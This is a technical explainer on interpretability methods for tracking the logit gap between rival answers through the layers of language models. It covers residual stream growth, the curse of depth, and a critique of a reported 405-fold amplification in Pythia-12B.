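Reading the gap between two candidates requires fixing both candidates, and the exact tokens that represent them, before looking at any layer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead compares the right answer with whichever rival scores highest at each layer. This shows whether the right answer scores higher than every rival, but the top rival can change between layers, so the curve doesn't follow one pair.

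For the prompt "Anna's home city is", the candidates should be "Oslo" and "Rome" with a leading space, because many tokenisers treat a word with a leading space as a different token from the same word without one. If an answer has several tokens, researchers usually use only the first. This fails when both candidates start with the same token, so "New York" and "New Delhi" would have a gap of zero at every layer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) avoids this by removing tokens that the candidates share.

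For questions about the next token, the gap is best read at the last position. An average over positions includes streams used to predict other words, so it suits questions about the text as a whole. The average can also depend heavily on the first few tokens, whose streams are often unusual. The J-lens code skips the first 16 positions for this reason.

Record the gap before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* takes readings at the first two of these points in every layer. (Pythia models run attention and the MLP side by side, so no state exists between them, but one can still measure what each adds.)

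The raw gap, x·w, and the normalised gap can move in opposite directions, so it helps to report both. If an MLP raises the raw gap from 2 to 3 but also raises σ from 1 to 2, the normalised gap falls from 2 to 1.5. At the last layer, the normalised logit-lens gap should equal the gap in the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this match for every prompt, which catches mistakes such as normalising twice.

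The last layer at which the gap changes sign is worth noting because the eventual winner of the pair stays ahead from then on. Earlier changes often mean little, because noise can flip the sign of a gap close to zero. Even the last change does not show that the winner was determined at that layer, since the deciding information may have been present earlier in a form the lens could not read.

Some of the gap may not depend on the prompt. One way to remove this part is to swap the names, which changes the right answer but almost nothing else. Suppose the gap between Oslo and Rome at some layer is +1.0 when the question is about Anna and −0.2 when it is about Ben. Half the sum, 0.4, is the part that favors Oslo in both prompts. Half the difference, 0.6, is the part that depends on whose home the question is about.

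A neutral prompt serves the same purpose when no swap is possible. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies instructions not to use a particular word. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose through the layers almost identically on prompts where the model would later obey and prompts where it would fail. With the instruction, the two groups separated in the last layers, so the separation depended on the instruction and was not just a difference between easy and hard prompts.

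Unrelated word pairs show how much gaps grow in general. If the average absolute gap between "table" and "green" grows 20-fold, a 20-fold increase in the gap between "Oslo" and "Rome" is not unusual. The unrelated words should be about as common as the candidates.

Repeating the measurement on many prompts and resampling those prompts gives an interval for each layer. If the measurement uses group averages, the examples in each group should be resampled too. The plot should show individual prompts as well as the average, because the average can change gradually even when the gap jumps suddenly on every prompt. For example, if the gap jumps from −2 to +2 on each of ten prompts, each at a different layer between 20 and 29, the average rises steadily across those layers.

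### When the starting gap is near zero

Growth factors are tempting because they reduce the whole curve to one number, but like gain, they are unreliable when the number they divide by is close to zero:

| Starting gap | Final gap | Growth factor | Increase in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 400 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 3.90 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 40 | 7.80 |
| −0.01 | 4 | −400 | 4.01 |

The first two prompts are practically the same, but one growth factor is ten times the other. The third prompt ends with twice the gap of the first but has only a tenth of its growth factor, so ranking prompts by growth factor can put them in the wrong order. In the last row, B starts ahead by a negligible amount, which makes the factor negative.

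Measurement error makes this worse. If a starting gap of 0.01 could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the true value might be 0.03, which gives a growth factor of 133, or −0.01, which makes a growth factor meaningless. The error has little effect on the increase in logits, which stays between 3.97 and 4.01. The starting gap also usually comes from the early layers, where lenses are least reliable and a fixed preference for the more common word could easily exceed 0.01.

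It is better to report the starting gap, the final gap and the difference between them than the ratio of the final gap to the starting one. It also helps to divide each gap by the typical gap between unrelated pairs at the same layer. If that typical gap is 0.5 early on and 2 at the end, a gap that goes from 0.01 to 4 starts at 0.02 times the typical size and ends at twice it. The starting gap is then clearly indistinguishable from zero, so there is no reason to divide by it.

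In Pythia-12B, Johnson and Huo's measure was essentially zero at the input and briefly negative in the next few layers, so a figure like 405-fold depends heavily on which early layer they divided by.

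## Does the growing residual stream drown out early heads?

In most current language models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, while a vector that an early head added stays the same size. By the last layers, that vector may be a tiny part of the stream. This makes late layers less sensitive to it, but the head doesn't necessarily lose any of its share of the final logit gap.

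### Why the stream gets longer

Every head and MLP adds a vector to the residual stream, and adding a vector at right angles to the stream makes the stream longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates this growth. If L vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up to L, so the stream's length is about √L. The next vector then also needs a length of about √L to change the stream's direction much.

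Training can produce these longer vectors by enlarging the weights of later components, including the learned weights G in their normalisation step. The growth then compounds. If every layer adds a vector that is at right angles to the stream and 30% as long, the stream lengthens by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 4.4%, per layer. In GPT-2 XL, the stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer through most of the 48 layers.

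Normalisation may encourage this growth. Each component reads a rescaled copy of the stream, which contains little information about how long a vector must be to cancel something already there. Adding a longer vector on top is easier than cancelling. The extra length makes little difference to later components, because they rescale the stream too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls the stream's size "close to free in the forward direction".

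Growth varies widely between models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measured the length of average streams for sets of related examples. From the first layer to the last, it grew 136-fold in Llama 3.1 8B and between 90- and 192-fold in four Qwen models, but only 7-fold in Pythia-12B and 5-fold in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention steps and 32 MLPs. If each had added a vector as long as the starting stream, and all the vectors had pointed the same way, the stream would have grown only 65-fold. At least some of the vectors must therefore have been longer than the starting stream.

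These factors depend on which layer the measurement starts from, since Llama's average stream had a length of only 0.7 at the first layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports just 4.4-fold growth in Qwen3-8B across the layers it analysed. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the stream's length stayed fairly flat for the first three quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. In such a model, an early head's vector would keep roughly the same share of the stream's length until the last quarter.

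### What late layers read

Suppose a head in layer 3 writes a vector of length 0.5 into a stream of length 10, so the vector is 5% as long as the stream. If the stream's length is 50 by the last layer, the vector is 1% as long as the stream.

With 2,500 entries and G equal to 1, normalisation gives every stream a length of 50, so the head's part of the normalised stream shrinks from 2.5 in layer 4 to 0.5 in the last layer. If the rest of the stream pointed in a random direction, its typical size along any one direction would be 1. A component that responds to the head's direction would then receive a signal 2.5 times as large as the noise in layer 4, but only half as large in the last layer.

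Trained streams are not random, though. Other components may write very little along the direction an early head writes in, and a late head can have large weights for that direction. The early head's output can then determine where the late head attends, even if that output has only 1% of the stream's length.

How strongly later layers respond to a head also depends on the length of their outputs. Suppose a layer's output is 30% as long as the stream, and a small relative change in its input causes an equal relative change in its output. When the stream has length 10, a head's vector of length 0.5 changes the input by 5%, which changes the layer's output, of length 3, by 0.15. When the stream has length 50, the same vector changes the input by only 1%, but the output has length 15, so it again changes by 0.15. The growing stream weakens the response only if the layers' outputs grow more slowly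 than the stream.

Researchers use "dilution" for two different problems. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) uses it to mean that early features become hard for later layers to retrieve. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses it to mean that late layers must write very large vectors to have any influence on a residual stream that has grown large. A model can have the second problem without losing anything that its early heads wrote.

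### What counts at the final readout

After the last layer, the model divides the whole residual stream by the same σ. If a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 36 both write 0.5 in the direction from B to D, each contributes 0.5/σ to the final gap, so the division doesn't shrink the early head's contribution any more than the late head's.

The head's share falls only if other components write more along that same direction. Suppose the head's 0.5 is the whole gap, and the stream's length then grows from 10 to 50 entirely at right angles to that direction. The head's share is still 100%, but the gap shrinks from 2.5 logits to 0.5 because σ rises from 0.2 to 1. D goes from being about 12 times as likely as B to only 1.6 times as likely. The longer stream would have weakened a contribution from layer 36 by just as much.

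An early head and a late head with equal direct effects can have very different total effects, because more layers can respond to the early one. How much they respond seems to change about halfway through many models.

### What changes at mid-depth

Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and then dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention. So in the second half of this model, the layers' outputs were smaller relative to the stream than in the first half, except in the last few layers, which went against the trend.

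They also measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream, which is positive when the layer adds more of what the stream already contains and negative when it removes part of it. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle.

A positive cosine in the second half may only mean that the stream gets longer, which the final normalisation cancels, so it isn't enough to conclude that the second half amplifies what early heads wrote. The cosine also describes the whole stream and can't show whether a layer removed or reinforced one particular head's vector.

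They tested influence more directly by skipping layers. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed the later layers' outputs. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it still mattered for the next-token prediction. They concluded that the late layers do important work, but mostly independently of one another.

Another version of the test skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. So in Llama 3.1 70B, a head that writes at an earlier position, like the one that copied Anna's name in the Oslo example, probably has to be in the first half of the network to affect later positions.

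Replacing one token's residual stream with an uninformative average changed the answer to an arithmetic problem only when done before about the middle of the model. By then, attention had apparently already copied the needed information to later positions.

This suggests that a head in the first half can have a gain well above or below 1, while a head in the second half is likely to have a gain closer to 1. The experiments can't show whether the layers in the first half raise or lower the gain, because they measure only the size of the changes in later outputs. They also take the largest change over all positions and prompts, so a typical change could be much smaller.

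Some early outputs remain readable many layers later. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and checked whether that later layer's output changed. The effect was small for most pairs of layers but strong for a few, and the layers in those pairs weren't always close together.

The clearest example is Qwen 3 32B. Its early layers seem to make very little use of one another's outputs at earlier positions. These outputs stay in the stream until about layer 40, where one layer combines information from many of them. The dozens of layers that have added to the stream by then have not drowned out the early outputs.

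The other Qwen 3 models showed a pattern closer to Llama's but less pronounced. The outputs of their late layers grew more in proportion to the residual stream, especially in the 14B model. The version of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds the OLMo 2 models, and Csordás and colleagues report the same overall division between the two halves of the network.

### How much of the depth is effective?

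Researchers call the part of the network before this change its effective depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures it in Qwen 2.5 models by finding three layers: where the cosine turns from negative to positive, where the difference between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

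The results for the four base models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, are as follows:

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Lens difference halves | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers but that these make up a stable fraction of the total. The cosine measure roughly supports this. The lens measures increase somewhat with model size and would put the 32B model's effective depth at about 60 layers rather than 43. However, a lens shows when the prediction becomes readable, not when layers stop building on the output of earlier layers.

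The lens measures can also be erratic. For a 1.5B model trained to reason at length, one measure gave an effective depth of layer 1 on mathematics problems, and the other gave layer 23. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

They found no sign that models trained for long reasoning use more of their depth, or that harder problems require more of it. A later paper, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (April 2026), partly contradicts this. It tested models on family relationships that take several steps to work out. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier questions, and models generally used more layers to combine information when the chain of relationships was longer. The evidence was limited in ordinary pretrained models and clearer after training on the task. The number of layers that build on a head's output may therefore depend on the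 prompt.

Extra depth may also just spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual streams of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because the errors of many similar layers average out. If so, doubling the number of layers would not give an early head twice as many separate stages of amplification.

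### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to the growing residual stream. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and DeepSeek-7B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference.

BERT-Large showed the opposite pattern on a reading test, with its late layers mattering most. BERT is a Post-Norm model, so its residual stream can't keep growing. Two small 12-layer models that differed only in where they normalised showed the same contrast.

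Their explanation concerns what happens to a small change in the stream as it passes through the later layers. Each layer passes the change along through the skip connection and adds a response of its own. Because the layer first divides its input by σ, a longer stream makes the response smaller. They derive an upper limit on how much all the layers together can enlarge a change:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_1}\right\rVert \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

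A and B are constants that depend on the model's weights. If σ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product has a ceiling, however many layers there are. For example, if A is 1, B is 0, and σ starts at 5 and grows by 10% per layer, the limit is 7.3 after 32 layers and 8.1 after 100, and further layers barely raise it. If σ² instead grows in proportion to the layer number, the limit is 6.8 after 32 layers but 37 after 100, and it keeps rising.

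When the factors are close to 1, a block (a layer's attention or MLP step) passes its input through almost unchanged. Its Jacobian is then close to the identity matrix, and Sun and colleagues found that deeper blocks in LLaMA2-7B come closer to this. Such a block leaves an early head's vector in the stream and adds almost no response to it, so it neither amplifies nor dilutes the head. If every layer after a head behaved this way, the head's gain would be 1.

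However, that conclusion does not necessarily hold for any particular head in a trained model, because small responses can accumulate across blocks. If each of 30 blocks enlarges a head's contribution by 2%, the total increase is 81%.

A block can also be close to the identity overall while responding strongly to one direction. Suppose a block in LLaMA2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, doubles vectors in one direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. Its Jacobian differs from the identity by 1 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is under 2% of the identity's own norm of 64. Yet the block doubles the contribution of any head that writes in that direction. Sun and colleagues also averaged the Jacobian over tokens, which could hide responses that vary with context.

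The derivation assumes that the weights and the stream are random and independent, and that A and B stay constant with depth. Training can enlarge the weights of later layers, as the growth in Llama suggests. The ceiling also applies only to the length of a change, so it doesn't limit the effect on one logit gap. A head that writes almost at right angles to the direction from B to D has a tiny direct effect, so its gain can exceed any such ceiling if later layers turn its vector toward that direction.

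Experiments with models of different depths support part of the account. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. In the deeper models, the final residual stream had a larger norm and the Jacobians were closer to the identity. The researchers also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%. The fraction of useful layers fell from 0.75 to 0.53 as the models got deeper.

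That test measures nonlinearity, but a linear layer can also amplify a head by multiplying its direction by two. Muhtar and colleagues also found that the deepest of the four models was still the best and had the largest number of useful layers.

### Late layers matter more in some tests

Whether late layers seem dispensable depends partly on how researchers score a model. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include several of the researchers behind the curse of depth, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Only the earliest layers were critical when they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, but removing middle and late layers also sharply reduced accuracy when the models had to write out their answers.

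One possible reason is that small changes in each token's probabilities can add up over a long answer. A head could therefore change a whole reply even if its effect on one token, measured by a single logit gap, looks small.

Song and colleagues also removed individual heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Most removals had little effect on accuracy on school mathematics problems, but some lowered it by about 0.6. A head can therefore have a large effect even in the last layer, where the stream is near its longest and only one MLP follows to amplify the head's output.

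### What scaling the normalisation changes

Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy called LayerNorm Scaling. In layer l, the model multiplies the normalised input by 1/√l before attention or the MLP uses it:

$$h_l = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)$$

Later components therefore receive smaller inputs and tend to write smaller outputs, which slows the growth of the stream. In a 12-layer model, the variance of the last layer's output fell from as much as 175 to about 25. Length scales with the square root of variance, so the stream became about 2.6 times shorter. An early head's vector of the same size would then make up about 2.6 times as large a fraction of the stream.

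Before any change in the weights, however, the last layer receives a smaller signal from the head, because the remedy also multiplies that layer's input by 1/√12, or 0.29, and the product of 2.6 and 0.29 is about 0.76. The rest of the input shrinks too, and the head's vector stands out more clearly from it. Training could also undo the scaling by making the weights larger, so the remedy must work mainly by changing which weights training finds.

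It improved the models. In a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In the small model, removing late layers did more damage than before, which suggests those layers had become more useful.

Other groups have had less success with LayerNorm Scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no clear improvement in the use of late layers, and its measurements suggest that the scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers. It also found that adding layers in the middle of the network during training worked better. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while a method that widens the stream instead of damping it had the lowest loss at every depth up to 512 layers. The stream's growth may therefore not be what makes late layers weak.

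More radical designs change how the layers' outputs combine. *DepthBench* (2026) compared 32-layer models by skipping layers and scoring the effect on later ones. With ordinary pre-normalisation, about 1% of the scores for late layers exceeded 0.45. With Attention Residuals, which give each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs, about 16% did. A later layer in such a model can give more weight to the output that contains an early head's contribution, so that contribution need not be drowned out by everything written since.

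Making late layers more influential can also dilute what early heads wrote. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) rescales each layer's output so that it turns the stream by a controlled amount, whatever the stream's length, which prevents late layers from becoming too weak to matter. But every turn towards a new direction reduces the fraction of the stream that earlier components wrote. If 36 layers each turned the stream by 15 degrees towards unrelated directions, a vector from before the first turn would keep about 29% of its original share of the stream's length.

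## What does the 405-fold growth reported in Pythia-12B show?

Johnson and Huo's main evidence that depth amplifies tipping is a measurement they published in May 2026. They ran a short question and a set of prepared answers through Pythia-12B and measured x, the raw gap between undesirable (D) and desirable (B) content, at each layer from the input to the last. On three contested questions, the gap grew 327- to 405-fold.

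### The measurement

The main test used a sequence of 65 tokens. Five came from the question "Is the Earth flat?", 31 from desirable answers and 29 from undesirable ones. Johnson and Huo recorded the residual stream at 37 points, the input and the output of each of the 36 layers. At each point they averaged the stream over the question's tokens to get C. To get B and D, they ran each answer phrase through the model on its own and averaged the results. Then they computed

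$$x_L = C_L \cdot (D_L - B_L)$$

At the input, x was close to zero. It was briefly negative (favouring B) in the next few layers, then rose from layer 3 onwards. The questions about vaccines and hurting people gave similar growth. The control question, "What is the capital of France?", gave only 25-fold growth. At a steady rate from layer 3 to layer 36, x would have grown by about 20% per layer for the contested questions and 10% for the control.

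Johnson and Huo also tracked how the tokens grouped. They linked two tokens when the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.90, then measured what fraction of the tokens belonged to the largest cluster. Question, desirable and undesirable tokens merged in the middle layers, but the desirable and undesirable tokens had separated by the last layer.

Huo and Johnson interpret these results as two stages, in which the layers first build the direction that separates B from D and then amplify the gap along it, much more for contested questions than for a plain fact. Their July paper describes this geometry as "constructed through depth rather than inherited in decision-ready form".

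The early change of sign is some evidence for the first stage. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor cannot make a negative x positive, so either the directions changed or D lengthened more than B. But x was so close to zero at that point that a slight change would have been enough to flip its sign.

### How much comes from longer vectors?

x is the product of two vectors, C and the difference D − B. If each becomes 20 times as long and the angle between them stays the same, x grows 400-fold, even though C points no more towards D than before.

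Pythia-12B's stream probably doesn't lengthen that much. *Time in the Residual Stream* found 7-fold growth in this model's average streams between the first and last layers. If both C and D − B grew 7-fold, x would grow 49-fold. That is about twice the growth in the control, but x grew 7 to 8 times as much as that on the contested questions, so there either D and B moved apart faster than the stream lengthened, or C turned towards D.

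This is a rough estimate, because the 7-fold figure comes from other texts and depends on the starting layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports 3.7-fold growth across five layers of a Pythia model. In GPT-2 small, *Intrinsic Structure* measured growth of about 11% per layer. If two vectors each grew at that rate, their product would grow by 23% per layer, slightly more than the contested questions require.

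In February, Johnson and Huo wrote that the stream's length varies by only 2 to 6% across layers. If so, longer vectors could explain almost none of the growth. But *Intrinsic Structure* reports that the stream grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, one of the six models in Johnson and Huo's paper, which is hard to reconcile with their figure.

According to Huo and Johnson, the supplement to their July paper separates the distance between B and D, the angle, and the growth in length. The main text gives no figures for these three parts and describes the gap only as "strongly amplified relative to a factual control".

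A simple check would be to use the ratio from their February paper, which divides the gap by the largest dot product among the question, B and D vectors. If every vector lengthens at the same rate and the angles stay fixed, this ratio doesn't change with depth. If it rises from layer to layer in Pythia-12B, something other than general lengthening is contributing to the growth.

### A small difference between large numbers

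We can also write x as C·D − C·B. In the six smaller models, these two products were nearly equal. Johnson and Huo found that the flat-Earth gap was only 1.7 to 3.1% of the largest dot product in the second-to-last layer. A small change in either average could therefore change x a lot.

They also report that this gap was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the difference between the two cosines, because the dot products include the vectors' lengths. So at least 90% of a typical gap came from D being longer than B. For example, if C and B have length 1, D has length 1.03, and C's cosine is 0.900 with D and 0.899 with B, the dot products are 0.927 and 0.899. Only about 0.001 of that 0.028 gap comes from C pointing more towards D.

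Johnson and Huo include length because, in their simple model, attention uses raw dot products and a delayed tip requires D to be longer than B. But Pythia normalises the stream before each attention layer, and its unembedding never uses these averages of answer phrases. The difference in length between the averages therefore has no direct effect on the next token.

One reply to the point about length is that rescaling C alone cannot change the sign of x. Huo and Johnson note that x and x divided by the length of the stream cross zero at the same place. But dividing D and B by their own lengths can change the sign. If C's cosine were 0.890 with D and 0.900 with B in the example, the raw products would be 0.917 for D and 0.900 for B, so D would lead by raw product and B by cosine. In their February paper, Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the two versions can disagree when the difference between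 the cosines is very small. The reply also doesn't address how much the lead grew, because the sign of x only shows which candidate leads.

### The first token may dominate the averages

C is an average over all five tokens of the question, but the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. The average may also give most of its weight to the first position, which contains the least information.

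In many language models, a few numbers in the first token's vector are very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values more than 10,000 times the median. These values stayed almost the same whatever the text. Setting them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's performance, but replacing them with their averages barely changed it. They therefore act as a fixed part of the model and contain almost no information about the text.

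*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also documents massive activations in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the first position's norm reached 10 to 42 times that of other positions, depending on the model. Pythia-12B belongs to the same family, so its first position probably has a similarly large norm.

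This could affect x. Suppose, for example, that the first token's vector has a length of 20 and is the same in every text, while every other token's vector has a length of 1. In the average over the five tokens of "Is the Earth flat?", the first token, "Is", contributes a vector of length 4. "Is" can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the Earth.

If the 31 desirable and 29 undesirable tokens come from six phrases each, as in the group's other tests, the desirable phrases average 5.17 tokens and the undesirable ones 4.83. The first token then contributes 20/5.17 = 3.87 to B and 20/4.83 = 4.14 to D, simply because the undesirable phrases are shorter. Its contribution to x is

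$$4 \times (4.14 - 3.87) \approx 1.1$$

If the other tokens' vectors are unrelated to one another, they can contribute only about 0.2, so x would be positive for any five-token question, whatever its topic. If the control's phrases were equally long in both groups, the first token's contribution would cancel, and x would be much smaller.

Nobody appears to have tested whether massive values explain the growth in Pythia-12B. These values usually appear abruptly in an early layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that blocks near the end of the network then cancel them by adding the opposite vector. If massive values dominated x, it should jump early and fall near the end, so a smooth rise through the last layers would point to another cause. The easiest test is to recompute x with the first token left out of every average.

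### Is the control a fair comparison?

The best reply to these objections is that growth was 13 to 16 times as large on the contested questions as on the control. A general lengthening of C should affect all four questions about equally, so something about the contested questions, or the answers chosen for them, must account for the difference.

The difference may come from the wording of the questions rather than from their being contested. All three contested questions are yes-or-no questions that contain the undesirable answer ("flat", "dangerous" and "fun to hurt people"), while the control names neither the right city nor a wrong one. C could therefore resemble D more than B in the contested cases because it shares some words with D, even if the model has no tendency to choose D.

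Shared words should already matter at the input, where each token's vector represents little more than the token itself. The near-zero x there is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the vectors are short, which also makes x small. Dividing x by the vectors' lengths would show whether the question already resembled D. Asking "Is the Earth round?" with the same answer phrases would be a better test. If x still grew strongly towards D, shared words would be an unlikely explanation. "Is London the capital of France?" would be a better-matched control.

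The answers differ as well. Johnson and Huo described the control's two groups as "semantically near-identical" in their February paper. Across the six smaller models, the control's gap ranged from −0.5% to 1.1% of the largest dot product. A growth factor calculated from a gap so close to zero is unreliable. The flat-Earth question has an equally settled answer, so the contrast may be between answers that differ a lot and answers that differ by one name, rather than between "contested" and "factual" questions.

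Some evidence suggests that the contested direction doesn't just reflect how the prompts were worded. Johnson and Huo compared it with a "refusal direction", found by contrasting a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. At the second-to-last layer, the cosine between the two directions was 0.38 to 0.65 for the contested topics and 0.04 for the control. The contested direction partly reflects harmful content in general. That overlap doesn't explain why the gap grew, and one control can't show how much growth varies among ordinary factual questions.

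### Do the clusters have a special meaning?

Tokens can merge in the middle layers without any competition between B and D. Vectors inside language models tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of every decoder-only model it examined, including Pythia-2.8B. So a cluster that forms in the middle of the network and breaks up near the end is roughly what one would expect on any text.

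The threshold of 0.90 is not very demanding either. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that the average cosine between random pairs of vectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in six representative models from other families. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 between the last tokens of different prompts in a Pythia model. Tokens in the same sequence probably have more similar vectors, because they attend to many of the same earlier tokens.

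Large clusters also form easily because a token needs only one link to join, even if it is unlike most of the tokens in the cluster. If links among 65 tokens were random, a large cluster would begin to form once about 1 pair in 64 exceeded the threshold.

Subtracting the average vector for ordinary text before computing the cosines would remove much of this background similarity. Running an unrelated 65-token passage through the model would show how much clustering is normal. The late separation of B and D is more interesting than the merging, because general anisotropy doesn't explain why tokens would separate by meaning. Shared vocabulary might explain the separation, since each group repeats some of its own words.

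### Which kind of amplification is this?

The result supports growth in the raw gap and, for the contested questions, probably some growth relative to the length of the stream. Dividing 327 and 405 by the estimated 7-fold growth in C leaves 47 and 58, compared with about 4 for the control. But the first token, the shared words and the choice of phrases could all have contributed to those numbers, so they don't reliably measure how strongly depth favours D. One also can't convert them into a change in the next token's probability, because B and D are averages of phrases.

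Johnson and Huo did not isolate or ablate any heads in this test, so it provides no evidence about a head's share of the gap or its gain. The same curve could arise if one early head started the growth and later layers added to it, or if the late MLPs produced nearly all of it by themselves. Supporting the claim in their PNAS Nexus abstract that depth amplifies the single-head mechanism therefore requires a different experiment.

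That experiment would change one early head's output on the flat-Earth question and measure how much x and the logit gap between two actual next tokens change at the end. Repeating it for other heads in the same layer would show whether the chosen head's effect was unusual.

Johnson and Huo wrote in May that they would deposit the layer-by-layer data and notebooks in a public archive when the paper is published. No independent replication of the Pythia-12B measurement seems to have appeared. The model is free to download and the test uses only a few short phrases, so another group could repeat it with little effort.

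## How do gaps between answers change with depth in other models?

Several research groups have chosen two rival answers in advance and followed both through the layers of a model. Most of the gaps they found take one of four paths. In a made-up 40-layer model, where a positive gap favours answer A, the paths might look like this:

| Path | After layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 39 | Layer 40 |
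|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Late jump | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reversal | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3.8 | −4 |
| Growth, then a final reduction | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Three of the four paths end with the same gap, so the output alone is not enough to tell those three apart. The most informative studies also removed or altered heads and MLPs to find out which components produced a path.

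### A remembered fact against a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer with the fact it learned in training, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the prompt. It ranked the copied answer higher in 96% of cases.

Measured with the logit lens, the logits of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. The gap between them stayed near zero for the first five layers and then grew in favour of the copied answer, with attention adding more to it than the MLPs did. In the last of the 12 layers, however, attention reduced the gap by about 0.8.

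A few heads produced much of this effect. Two heads supplied 75% of layer 7's push towards the copied answer, and another two supplied 65% of layer 9's. Two other heads, one in each of the last two layers, supplied about 70% of the total push towards the remembered fact. They also attended to the false word, and they favoured the fact mainly by lowering the false word's logit.

The measured effect of the two late heads depends on the test. When Ortu and colleagues removed both, the share of prompts on which the fact outscored the false word fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. The second result shows the heads' effect outside their normal range, since a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5 and a head's weights normally add up to 1. In the ordinary run, the heads changed which word scored higher on only about 3.5% of prompts.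 They are also so close to the output that later layers have little chance to amplify their effect.

Pythia-6.9B gave a similar result. Boosting three of its heads raised the fact's share from 30% to 50%, and its last MLPs also favoured the fact.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement. After they filtered the prompts again, the main findings held in both models. In Pythia-6.9B, attention again contributed more than the MLPs, but its contributions were smaller and came from more layers and heads. Of these results, the one for Pythia-6.9B is closest to steady growth, which is also roughly the shape of Johnson and Huo's curve for Pythia-12B.

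The outcome depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the remembered fact about 50% of the time instead of 5%. Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as boosting the two heads. The original gap partly measured how readily the model finishes a sentence it has just read.

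The effect of boosting the two heads also depended on the topic. It made the correct answer rank above the false one most of the time for cars, electronics, and one related category, internet and telecoms. On other topics the false answer still usually ranked higher. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of the product names contain the correct answer, as "Honda Aviator" does.

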